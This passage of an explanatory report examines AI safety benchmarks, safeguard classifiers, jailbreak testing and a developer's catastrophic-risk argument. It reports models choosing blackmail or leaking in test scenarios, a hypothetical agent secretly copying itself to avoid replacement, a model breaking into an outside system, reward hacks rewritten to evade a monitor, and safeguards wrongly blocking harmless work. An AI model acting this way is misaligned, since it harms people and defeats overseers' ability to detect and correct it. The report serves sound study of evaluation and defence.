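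It is much safer to use the detector only as a final check. If a model fails, the developer can discard it and train another without using the detector's score as a reward. If the attempts are independent and the detector works equally well on each, a model that eventually passes still has only a 1.2 per cent chance of being deceptive. But developers are unlikely to discard an expensive model and start again. They will probably adjust the training and rerun the check, and each adjustment creates another chance that the model will pass while still being deceptive.

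## Whether trustworthiness benchmarks measure safety or capability

Most published evidence of a model's trustworthiness comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers often present higher scores on benchmarks for truthfulness, fairness, ethics and robustness as progress on safety. But a model may score higher simply because it knows more. For example, a model that has learned more medicine will probably repeat fewer medical myths.

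In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety scores follow general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean passing off gains in capability as gains in safety. Co-author Hendrycks had already asked researchers to improve safety relative to capability. The strongest models they tested were open models from early 2024, such as Llama 3 70B, so the exact figures are of little use for judging current systems, but the method is still useful.

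### A single score for capability

Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. They then found the weighted combination of these scaled scores on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. A model's capability score is its value on this combination.

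This one score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variance in the chat models' results and 78.3 per cent of the variance in the results of 27 base models, which have not been through the second stage of training.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is +1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues report the correlation as a percentage and score every benchmark so that a higher number means a safer model.

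Here is an invented example with four models and two capability tests:

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Fairness | Ignorance of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | −1.40 | 30 | 70 | 90 |
| B | 40 | 50 | −1.21 | 45 | 55 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 1.21 | 40 | 75 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 1.40 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

When there are only two capability tests and they are positively correlated, the first principal component weights them equally. Model A is 1.34 standard deviations below average in maths and 0.63 below in reading, so its capability score is

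(−1.34 − 0.63) / √2 ≈ −1.40

If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Only B and C swap ranks on truthfulness, so Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The same calculation gives 0 for fairness and −0.8 for ignorance of weapons.

A developer who averaged truthfulness and fairness would score D at 65 and A at 50, and could announce that D, the larger model, is more trustworthy. Including the weapons column changes the averages to 60 for D and 63 for A.

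### Which properties improve with capability

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40 per cent as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
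| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Recognising ethical considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Not assuming stereotypes when facts are missing | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Handling questions chosen to fool older models | ANLI | 81.5% |
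| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Avoiding power-seeking in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −46.1% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The results for human preference support the suspicion, shared by Critch, Hendrycks and Mazeika, that training a model to please people largely means making it more capable. This may be less true now. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is a commentator's impression of one model, but it suggests that more capability does not always make a model better at following people's intentions.

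More capable models are more robust to naturally difficult inputs. Among image classifiers, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often mislabel, was 97.9 per cent. But capability did not help chat models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's training to refuse. Critch gave robustness research a low score on the grounds that companies would pay for it anyway. That looks more reasonable for robustness to unusual conditions than for robustness to deliberate attacks.

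The negative results need to be read individually. The MACHIAVELLI result is moderate, and scores changed little from model to model, so it is weak evidence that power-seeking grows much with capability. The WMDP result is strong but unsurprising, because the benchmark consists of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and a model scores higher for safety by getting more of them wrong. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same point, noting that GPT-5 may rate worse than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 cannot.

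Greater capability could therefore reduce the risk of accidents caused by ignorance or misunderstanding while increasing the harm that a malicious user could do. A trustworthiness score that combined the two effects would hide this.

### Objections to the method

A property that improves with capability can still save lives. A self-driving car is safer if it recognises pedestrians better, even if the reason is that its vision system has improved in general. Ren and colleagues do not deny this, but argue that such properties will probably improve anyway as developers build larger models, so safety researchers should work on problems that will persist. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open whether the improvement will be sufficient or arrive before people rely on the system. Ordinary progress might raise a component's reliability from 90% to 99.9% when its use requires 99.9999%.

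The correlations also compare different models, whereas researchers often want to know whether a technique improves one particular model. A technique that makes a fixed model more truthful is useful even if larger models are also more truthful. Ren and colleagues reply that people soon stop holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular. One version of the BBQ bias test supplies all the facts needed for the answer, so it mostly measures reading comprehension. Its correlation with capability is 76.8 per cent. BBQ's creators presented this version as a comparison for the test's ambiguous questions, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety metric.

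The correlations also have wide margins of error. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 30 per cent would be compatible with a true value from about −10 to 60 per cent. The models were not independent, since eight of them were different sizes of Qwen 1.5. Some correlations also depended on how developers had trained the models. On jailbreaks written by people, the correlation was −79.2 per cent for base models and −31.4 per cent for chat models. On ambiguous BBQ questions, it was +30.8 per cent for base models and −37.3 per cent for chat models. The correlations therefore describe one group of models at one time, and developers may be able to change them.

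### Calibration and guessing

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence should be correct. Calibration also matters for control, because an overconfident robot in the off-switch game has a reason to bypass the human.

Whether calibration improves with capability depends on how one measures it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Suppose one model gives every answer with 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time, while another is right 90 per cent of the time but always claims to be certain:

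Calibrated model: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

Overconfident model: 0.9 × (1 − 1)² + 0.1 × (1 − 0)² = 0.10

The overconfident model gets the better Brier score because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues show that the score is the sum of the calibration error and a term that shrinks as accuracy improves. The calibration error alone is 0 for the first model and 0.01 for the overconfident one. In their data on chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy. The root mean square calibration error, which leaves out the accuracy-related term, had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent.

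Recent results on guessing show a similar separation. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge from a company that compares AI models. It defines a model's hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. In autumn 2026 it was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Yet Astra, Carbon and Opus have similar general capability, scoring 62, 60 and 59 on Artificial Analysis' overall index, according to the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

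Developers can evidently lower the rate without making a model less accurate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent in GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra does not necessarily mean that the problem then got worse, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

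A low hallucination rate does not mean that a model's answers are reliable. The rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly, and its net score of 67 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) implies that it got about 12 per cent wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore high, at 57 per cent, but only about 13 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of 8 per cent. If it answered 10 per cent of the questions correctly, it would get about 7 per cent wrong, and 42 per cent of the answers it gave would be wrong.

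The choice of denominator may also help explain some large disagreements between reported hallucination rates. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first announced a rate of 4.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, then changed the figure. A model that knew 92 per cent of the answers and guessed wrongly on half of the rest would be wrong on 4 per cent of all questions, but its rate by the formula above would be 50 per cent. The two organisations' tests presumably differed in other ways too. Anyone deciding whether to let a model run something dangerous needs both rates, and would also want to know how it behaves on the questions the job involves.

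### Newer models and agents

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a similar analysis on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with two tests of academic knowledge and compared it with how the models behaved as agents or in simulated situations. More capable models tended to complete more customer-service tasks (rank correlation +0.60), but they tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information (correlation between capability and safety −0.44).

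When Wang and colleagues added more models, for a total of 40, the second correlation shrank to −0.16. The difference could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the relationship has changed. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was +0.08 in the original group and +0.34 in the larger one. Ren and colleagues found negative correlations on their jailbreak tests, but they used different attacks and older models.

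A model's capability does not determine how safe it is. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85 per cent of decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1 per cent. Differences between developers remained after Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability. That would be expected if safety depends partly on how a company trains its models, although the study cannot show what caused the differences.

A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. A benchmark that awarded points at random would have a correlation of about zero. The study includes a less obvious example, R-Judge, in which a model reads 571 recordings of agents at work and labels each as safe or unsafe. The share of harmless recordings that a model correctly labels safe had a correlation of only +0.16 with one of the knowledge tests, but a model could get a perfect score on this measure by labelling everything safe.

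R-Judge's official score has the opposite weakness. It is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe recordings that the model catches). Because 52.7 per cent of the recordings are unsafe, a model that labels all of them unsafe has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.690

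Five of the 21 models that produced valid results scored lower than this, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe recordings to some extent.

Different agent-safety benchmarks also rank the same models differently. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent gets with a harmful task. It had the worst score for recognising harmless recordings in R-Judge, labelling 96 per cent of them unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so a small model can score well partly through incompetence, an advantage it would lose as it became more capable.

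Wang and colleagues first saw an apparent trade-off between these two benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the samples had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A company that compares its new model with half a dozen others could easily find such a pattern by chance.

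### Answering questions and taking actions

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) raises a more basic problem with safety benchmarks, many of which describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do or which action is right. In one example from the TrustLLM collection, the model is a babysitter who can either keep the child safe or expose it to something lethal. Such questions can fairly test whether a model knows what people consider ethical. Using them to predict an agent's behaviour also assumes that the answers would still hold once the model has tools and surrounding software, and that they would hold in real situations as well as described ones.

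Their main example compares a model answering a questionnaire with an AI agent working inside a company. The questionnaire tells the model that a safer version will replace it tomorrow, points out that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it will. An agent at work might learn of its replacement from an email about a new release, mixed in with unrelated messages. It would have to notice what the email meant for it and think of copying itself without anyone suggesting it. It could then act in many small steps, each harmless on its own, and adjust its plan to what happened. The software around it might also give it a memory and prompt it to plan, so it could reason differently from a model answering a single question.

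The most direct evidence they cite is that models which refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out when working as agents. In another experiment, standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Some of their other evidence is less relevant. For instance, tools greatly improve a model's accuracy on questions about dates, but this shows a change in what the system can do, not in what it tends to do. They acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary and that it is still unclear how far questionnaire answers predict what agents do.

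*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, supports the concern that models' answers to questionnaires may not predict their behaviour. In several of the benchmarks, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young list both ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI as questionnaires, so the correlations that Ren and colleagues found for them may be weak evidence of how agents would behave. The negative correlation for power-seeking is poor evidence that larger models will seek power in the world, and a positive correlation would have been equally poor evidence that they will not.

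Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that developers should test agents in realistic environments with real opportunities to misbehave. They also want evidence that a test can detect the behaviour it targets, which researchers could get by running it on models trained to behave that way. This would expose a test that catches nothing, but it would be less informative about whether a test can detect misbehaviour that arises without such training, for the same reasons that success at finding planted goals is hard to interpret.

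OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test closer to what they recommend. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is also the more capable model, so the comparison cannot show whether greater capability or better safety training produced the improvement. A perfect score can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one in Anthropic's tests until researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and a realistic environment protects against this only if the model believes it is real.

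## Safeguards against misuse: one model released in two forms

A model that can find flaws in software can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them. Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding flaws that in April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure important software in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the programme had about 50 members before Anthropic expanded it in June.

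On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing organisations. Both have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that restrict what it will do in cybersecurity and biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the November release described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), with Fable open to everyone and Mythos available to organisations by application.

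Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release describes some of the capabilities that the safeguards have to hold back. Anthropic gave several models a set of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to build a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take control of software. Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, succeeded in 88.4 per cent of 250 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.8, already on general sale, succeeded in 8.8 per cent. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also judged Mythos 5 capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once it was inside them, though the simulated networks used in its tests had no human defenders.

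Fable and Mythos share their weights, so only the safeguards prevent an anonymous customer from using these abilities. Lists of the properties that make AI trustworthy usually include robustness to deliberate attack. In many products, a lack of robustness leads to little worse than offensive text, but if Fable's safeguards failed completely, any customer could use it as if it were Mythos.

### How the safeguards work

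Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check each conversation for signs of misuse. In cybersecurity they work in two stages. A probe, a small detector trained on the model's activations, screens all traffic. If it flags a conversation, a second language model reviews it, and the two results together determine whether to block. The probe's designers know in advance what they want it to detect, unlike auditors searching for a hidden goal.

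Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges, then added attacks generated by automated systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, since these would make large-scale abuse possible. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, and the development of competing frontier models.

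When a classifier blocks a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 as the current fallback for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Innocent users get a somewhat worse answer, while attackers get only what the older model would have given them anyway. The fallback model needs testing too, since paddo (2026) observes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of version 5.1 ran on it.

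Besides using the classifiers, Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and keeps all traffic for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. The model's refusals alone would be a poor barrier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse, and accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation, somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

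### Attempts to break them

Before and during the June release, Anthropic and outside testers tried to get past the cyber safeguards. They distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one task, from universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all tasks of a given kind.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
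| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then parts of some longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier attack | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one task | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of simple tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 |

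Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and the comparison with Opus 4.8 shows a large improvement. But the public made 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours, or one every 36 seconds, so most must have been quick tries. The participants also lacked some tools that a serious attacker might have, and they were attacking similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, not Fable itself. Skilled testers with a few days got further. Another outside partner tried 30 published jailbreak techniques on Fable and got no harmful answers, but UK AISI's staff needed only hours to develop a technique that worked on single questions. Resistance to published techniques is therefore a weak guide to how well a system will resist experts.

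Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by the best testers, and promised quick repairs if a universal jailbreak became public. This standard is sensible for a service that its owner can update at any time, but would be poor for a safeguard that had to work unattended. By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in version 5.1.

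An attacker can also misuse somebody else's agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. The stop requests planted in Biyani and colleagues' shutdown trials were a mild example. Mythos 5 had the best result recorded up to then on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of this kind. However, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own safety tests for coding and computer use.

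### A small leak and many attempts

Suppose the safeguards miss one harmful attempt in 1,000, and that attempts succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − 0.999^*n*

If a system blocks 99.9 per cent of misuse attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5 per cent for 100 attempts, 63 per cent for 1,000 and more than 99.99 per cent for 10,000. Such a system will almost certainly fail against someone who can keep trying.

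Monitoring changes this a great deal. If each blocked attempt also carries a 1 per cent chance that the company notices and permanently shuts the attacker out, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent, however patient the attacker is. With ten such attackers working separately, though, the chance that at least one succeeds is back up to 61 per cent. The safeguards therefore depend on catching people as well as on blocking requests, which fits Anthropic's stated aim of making jailbreaks slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale.

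The example is too pessimistic in that a single leaked answer is rarely enough to cause a catastrophe. A serious cyberattack takes many steps, and the classifiers can intervene at each. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. But the example is also too optimistic, because real attempts are not independent. A universal jailbreak would keep working until somebody repaired the safeguards, so the leak rate could jump from one in 1,000 attempts to nearly all of them.

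### A jailbreak that unlocked very little

Three days after the June release, the US government applied export controls to both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and general access to Fable didn't return until 1 July.

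Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass had unlocked no unusual capability. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the number of jailbreaks is a poor measure of risk. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon bypass would score very low on added capability.

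Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but its comparison with weaker models is the right test, and others can repeat it. The episode still ended with a stricter classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding more often.

### Wrongly blocked requests

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak may then unlock only harmless requests, because the dangerous ones are further from the boundary between what is allowed and what is blocked. The margin inconveniences honest users. At launch, Fable sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, though Anthropic reported that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions overall.

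Anthropic has relaxed the safeguards several times since. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that work with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology, remained off limits. From September, version 5.1 let any user search source code for flaws, but paddo notes that it scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench because the cyber safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to security.

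Version 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than 5.1 in early testing, with about 60 per cent fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). It still blocks exploit writing, penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) and most biology research.

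These figures count justified and unjustified blocks together, so none of them is an error rate. A drop in blocks could mean that the classifiers have become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or simply that they let more requests through. Anthropic says the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as before, which would mean the classifiers have improved. Outsiders would need both the rate of missed attacks and the rate of blocked requests to confirm that.

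### How much help the model could give with weapons

Safeguards restrict access to a dangerous capability but do not remove it, so Anthropic also tests what the model could do without them. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the first, CB-1, could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. A model at the second, CB-2, could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

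Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, but this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The strongest evidence against it came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the three pairs without a specialist did better than all the pairs with one. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

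Six pairs provide only thin evidence that generalists with the model are better than specialists with it. If all the pairs were equally good, generalist pairs would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The specialists' lack of a visible advantage matters more for CB-2. However, Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans containing mistakes it had noticed. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Nobody tested the biological designs in a laboratory, so it is unknown whether any would have worked.

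In November, Anthropic again judged that its model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that no submission in its latest biology exercise had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders thought the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with the judgement but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed its mind. The complaint seems fair, because a threshold that depends on an overall impression is easy to move a little with each release.

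### Stolen weights and open weights

Fable's classifiers run alongside the model on computers belonging to Anthropic or its cloud partners, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights, though it did not think such states were prioritizing this. Protection against weight theft depends on ordinary computer security, however well the classifiers resist jailbreaks.

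Open-weight models pose the same problem without theft, because anyone can download them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, they would have matched its April abilities by October or November. The lag may be longer than average for an unusually strong model, but the restrictions probably delay wide access to these abilities by months rather than years.

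A delay of a few months does more to reduce cyber risk than biological risk. Software makers can find and patch many flaws in that time, which lowers the vulnerability term in the risk equation before the hazard becomes widespread. Developing a vaccine and getting it to billions of people takes longer, and nobody can start on a vaccine for a pathogen that does not exist yet. The delay could do more to reduce biological risk if governments used it to improve detection and protective equipment.

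Anthropic ran the June cyber capability tests on Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, so the published scores show what an approved customer or someone who stole the model could do. They are little guide to what an ordinary Fable user could do. Running a capable model without safeguards can also be dangerous in itself, as the intrusions by Claude models during 2026 showed.

### Who gets the stronger version

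The case for restricted access is that it gives defenders a head start. In a statement quoted in Pogorelec's article, Brian Grinstead of Mozilla said that successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, and that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures. An unnamed security firm reported that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. An attacker without Mythos might well have missed them too. But if a well-funded browser still had so many bugs left to find after a year of work, most other software is presumably in a worse state.

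Most defenders are outside the programme, and some of their work looks exactly like an attack, so a penetration tester without approval gets the older model. Anthropic has reduced this problem by setting up verification programmes for security and biology researchers and offering Mythos 5.2 to all its Enterprise customers through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. But a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have neither a corporate subscription nor the time to apply.

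Restricted access also gives a few organisations abilities that others lack, and Anthropic and the US government choose those organisations. When the export controls came into force, defenders everywhere lost both models, and a set of US organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Fable also limits users' ability to build competing AI models. Anthropic says this is because rivals might develop equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, but the limits also protect its business. At first, users could not see when these limits were operating. Anthropic later apologised, told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and made the safeguard visible.

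How the classifiers affect the risk of misuse depends on what would have happened without them. Anthropic had said that it would offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. This condition is close to the fixed reliability level in Critch's argument that robustness research mainly brings releases forward. Releasing Fable is far safer than selling an unprotected Mythos to the public. But it exposes the world to some additional misuse compared with leaving the model in the hands of about 50 organisations, while bringing much wider benefits. A more robust classifier reduces that additional misuse but does not eliminate it.

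## A company's argument that catastrophic risk is very low

Fable's safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model. Anthropic also has to judge whether a model might do serious damage on its own initiative. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with the limited release of Mythos Preview, concludes that this risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". It is an unusually detailed attempt to assess catastrophic risk from research findings.

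The claim covers only harmful actions that the model takes itself, and it excludes misuse and honest mistakes. Two months earlier, in the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had counted such mistakes in high-stakes situations as part of the threat. The harm is also mostly indirect. Anthropic gives priority to actions that would make a later catastrophe much more likely, for instance by raising its probability by half or more. An action that raised the chance of a global catastrophe from 2 to 3 per cent would count.

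Anthropic does not give a number for "very low". It also rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", so it uses the same phrase for two risks it considers different, and readers cannot tell how different they are.

### The attempt and its success

To cause harm, the model must attempt a damaging action, and the attempt must succeed:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

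Anthropic judges how likely an attempt is by assessing the model's alignment, and how likely an attempt is to succeed by assessing its own monitoring and security. It gives these estimates in words, not numbers. The method is appealing because two safeguards can together make the risk low even if neither is especially impressive. To use invented figures, if the chance of an attempt is 2 per cent and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 10 per cent, the risk is only 0.2 per cent.

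Anthropic applies this to six pathways. The model could deliberately do poor work across safety research in general, or undermine particular safety projects. It could plant hidden weaknesses in code for future misaligned models to use, or corrupt the data that trains them. It could copy its weights out of the company and operate independently, or run an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company. The first four would do most of their harm through later models, which is why Anthropic worries about a system that could not cause a catastrophe directly.

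Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview might manage all the tasks these require if nobody were watching and it could fail and try again, so the company doesn't rule any of them out for lack of ability. Its argument therefore depends on whether the model would try, and whether it could succeed secretly without practice. On the second point, Anthropic relies on AI systems that review much of the model's work afterwards, staff who follow up on the alerts, and ordinary computer security. It expects these to reveal most kinds of sabotage.

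The two halves of the argument share a weak point, because both use the same tests of how well the model can act covertly. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is much better at concealment than those tests suggest. Such a model could have passed the alignment assessment despite a hidden goal, and it could also evade monitoring. Let its chance of making an attempt be 20 per cent and its chance of success 80 per cent. If the overall averages are still 2 and 10 per cent, the risk becomes

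0.05 × 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.0105 × 0.063 ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 per cent, more than four times the earlier answer. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which the tests were wrong.

### Evidence that the model would not try

Anthropic believes that neither Opus 4.6 nor any of its predecessors could have concealed a consistent harmful goal through their very large-scale use, and it saw no warning signs of one. By this reasoning, models trained in a similar way should also lack such goals. Anthropic gives this argument less weight than it used to, because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than earlier releases. It also concedes that a sufficiently cautious model might do nothing suspicious for months.

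Warning signs also help only if somebody notices them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system during a test in January 2026. The incident is not evidence of a hidden goal, but the company did not discover it until August, even though it was in the company's own records.

The training data offers more direct evidence. Before training, Anthropic looks for tasks that would accidentally reward cheating or power-seeking. During training, it monitors the model for reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly. Researchers tested this monitoring on a varied set of known reward hacks, and it caught about 90 per cent of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. They then took hacks that it caught reliably and had Mythos Preview rewrite the records to look more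 innocent. All the hacks still raised the alarm after one rewriting attempt, but about 40 per cent no longer did after up to 50 attempts with access to the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train the model against this monitor.

In about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes, an error gave the code that calculated rewards access to the model's chain of thought. Anthropic generally avoids rewarding or penalising the chain of thought, since a model trained to make its reasoning look good may stop revealing what it is doing. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the model's reasoning. The same error affected the training of Opus 4.6, so comparing the two models is a poor way to find out.

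Training checks also can't catch every kind of misalignment. A model can still learn the wrong lesson from many examples that are each harmless, as the agent did when it learned to go to the coin's usual location. A model that already had a hidden goal might deliberately produce training data that looks good.

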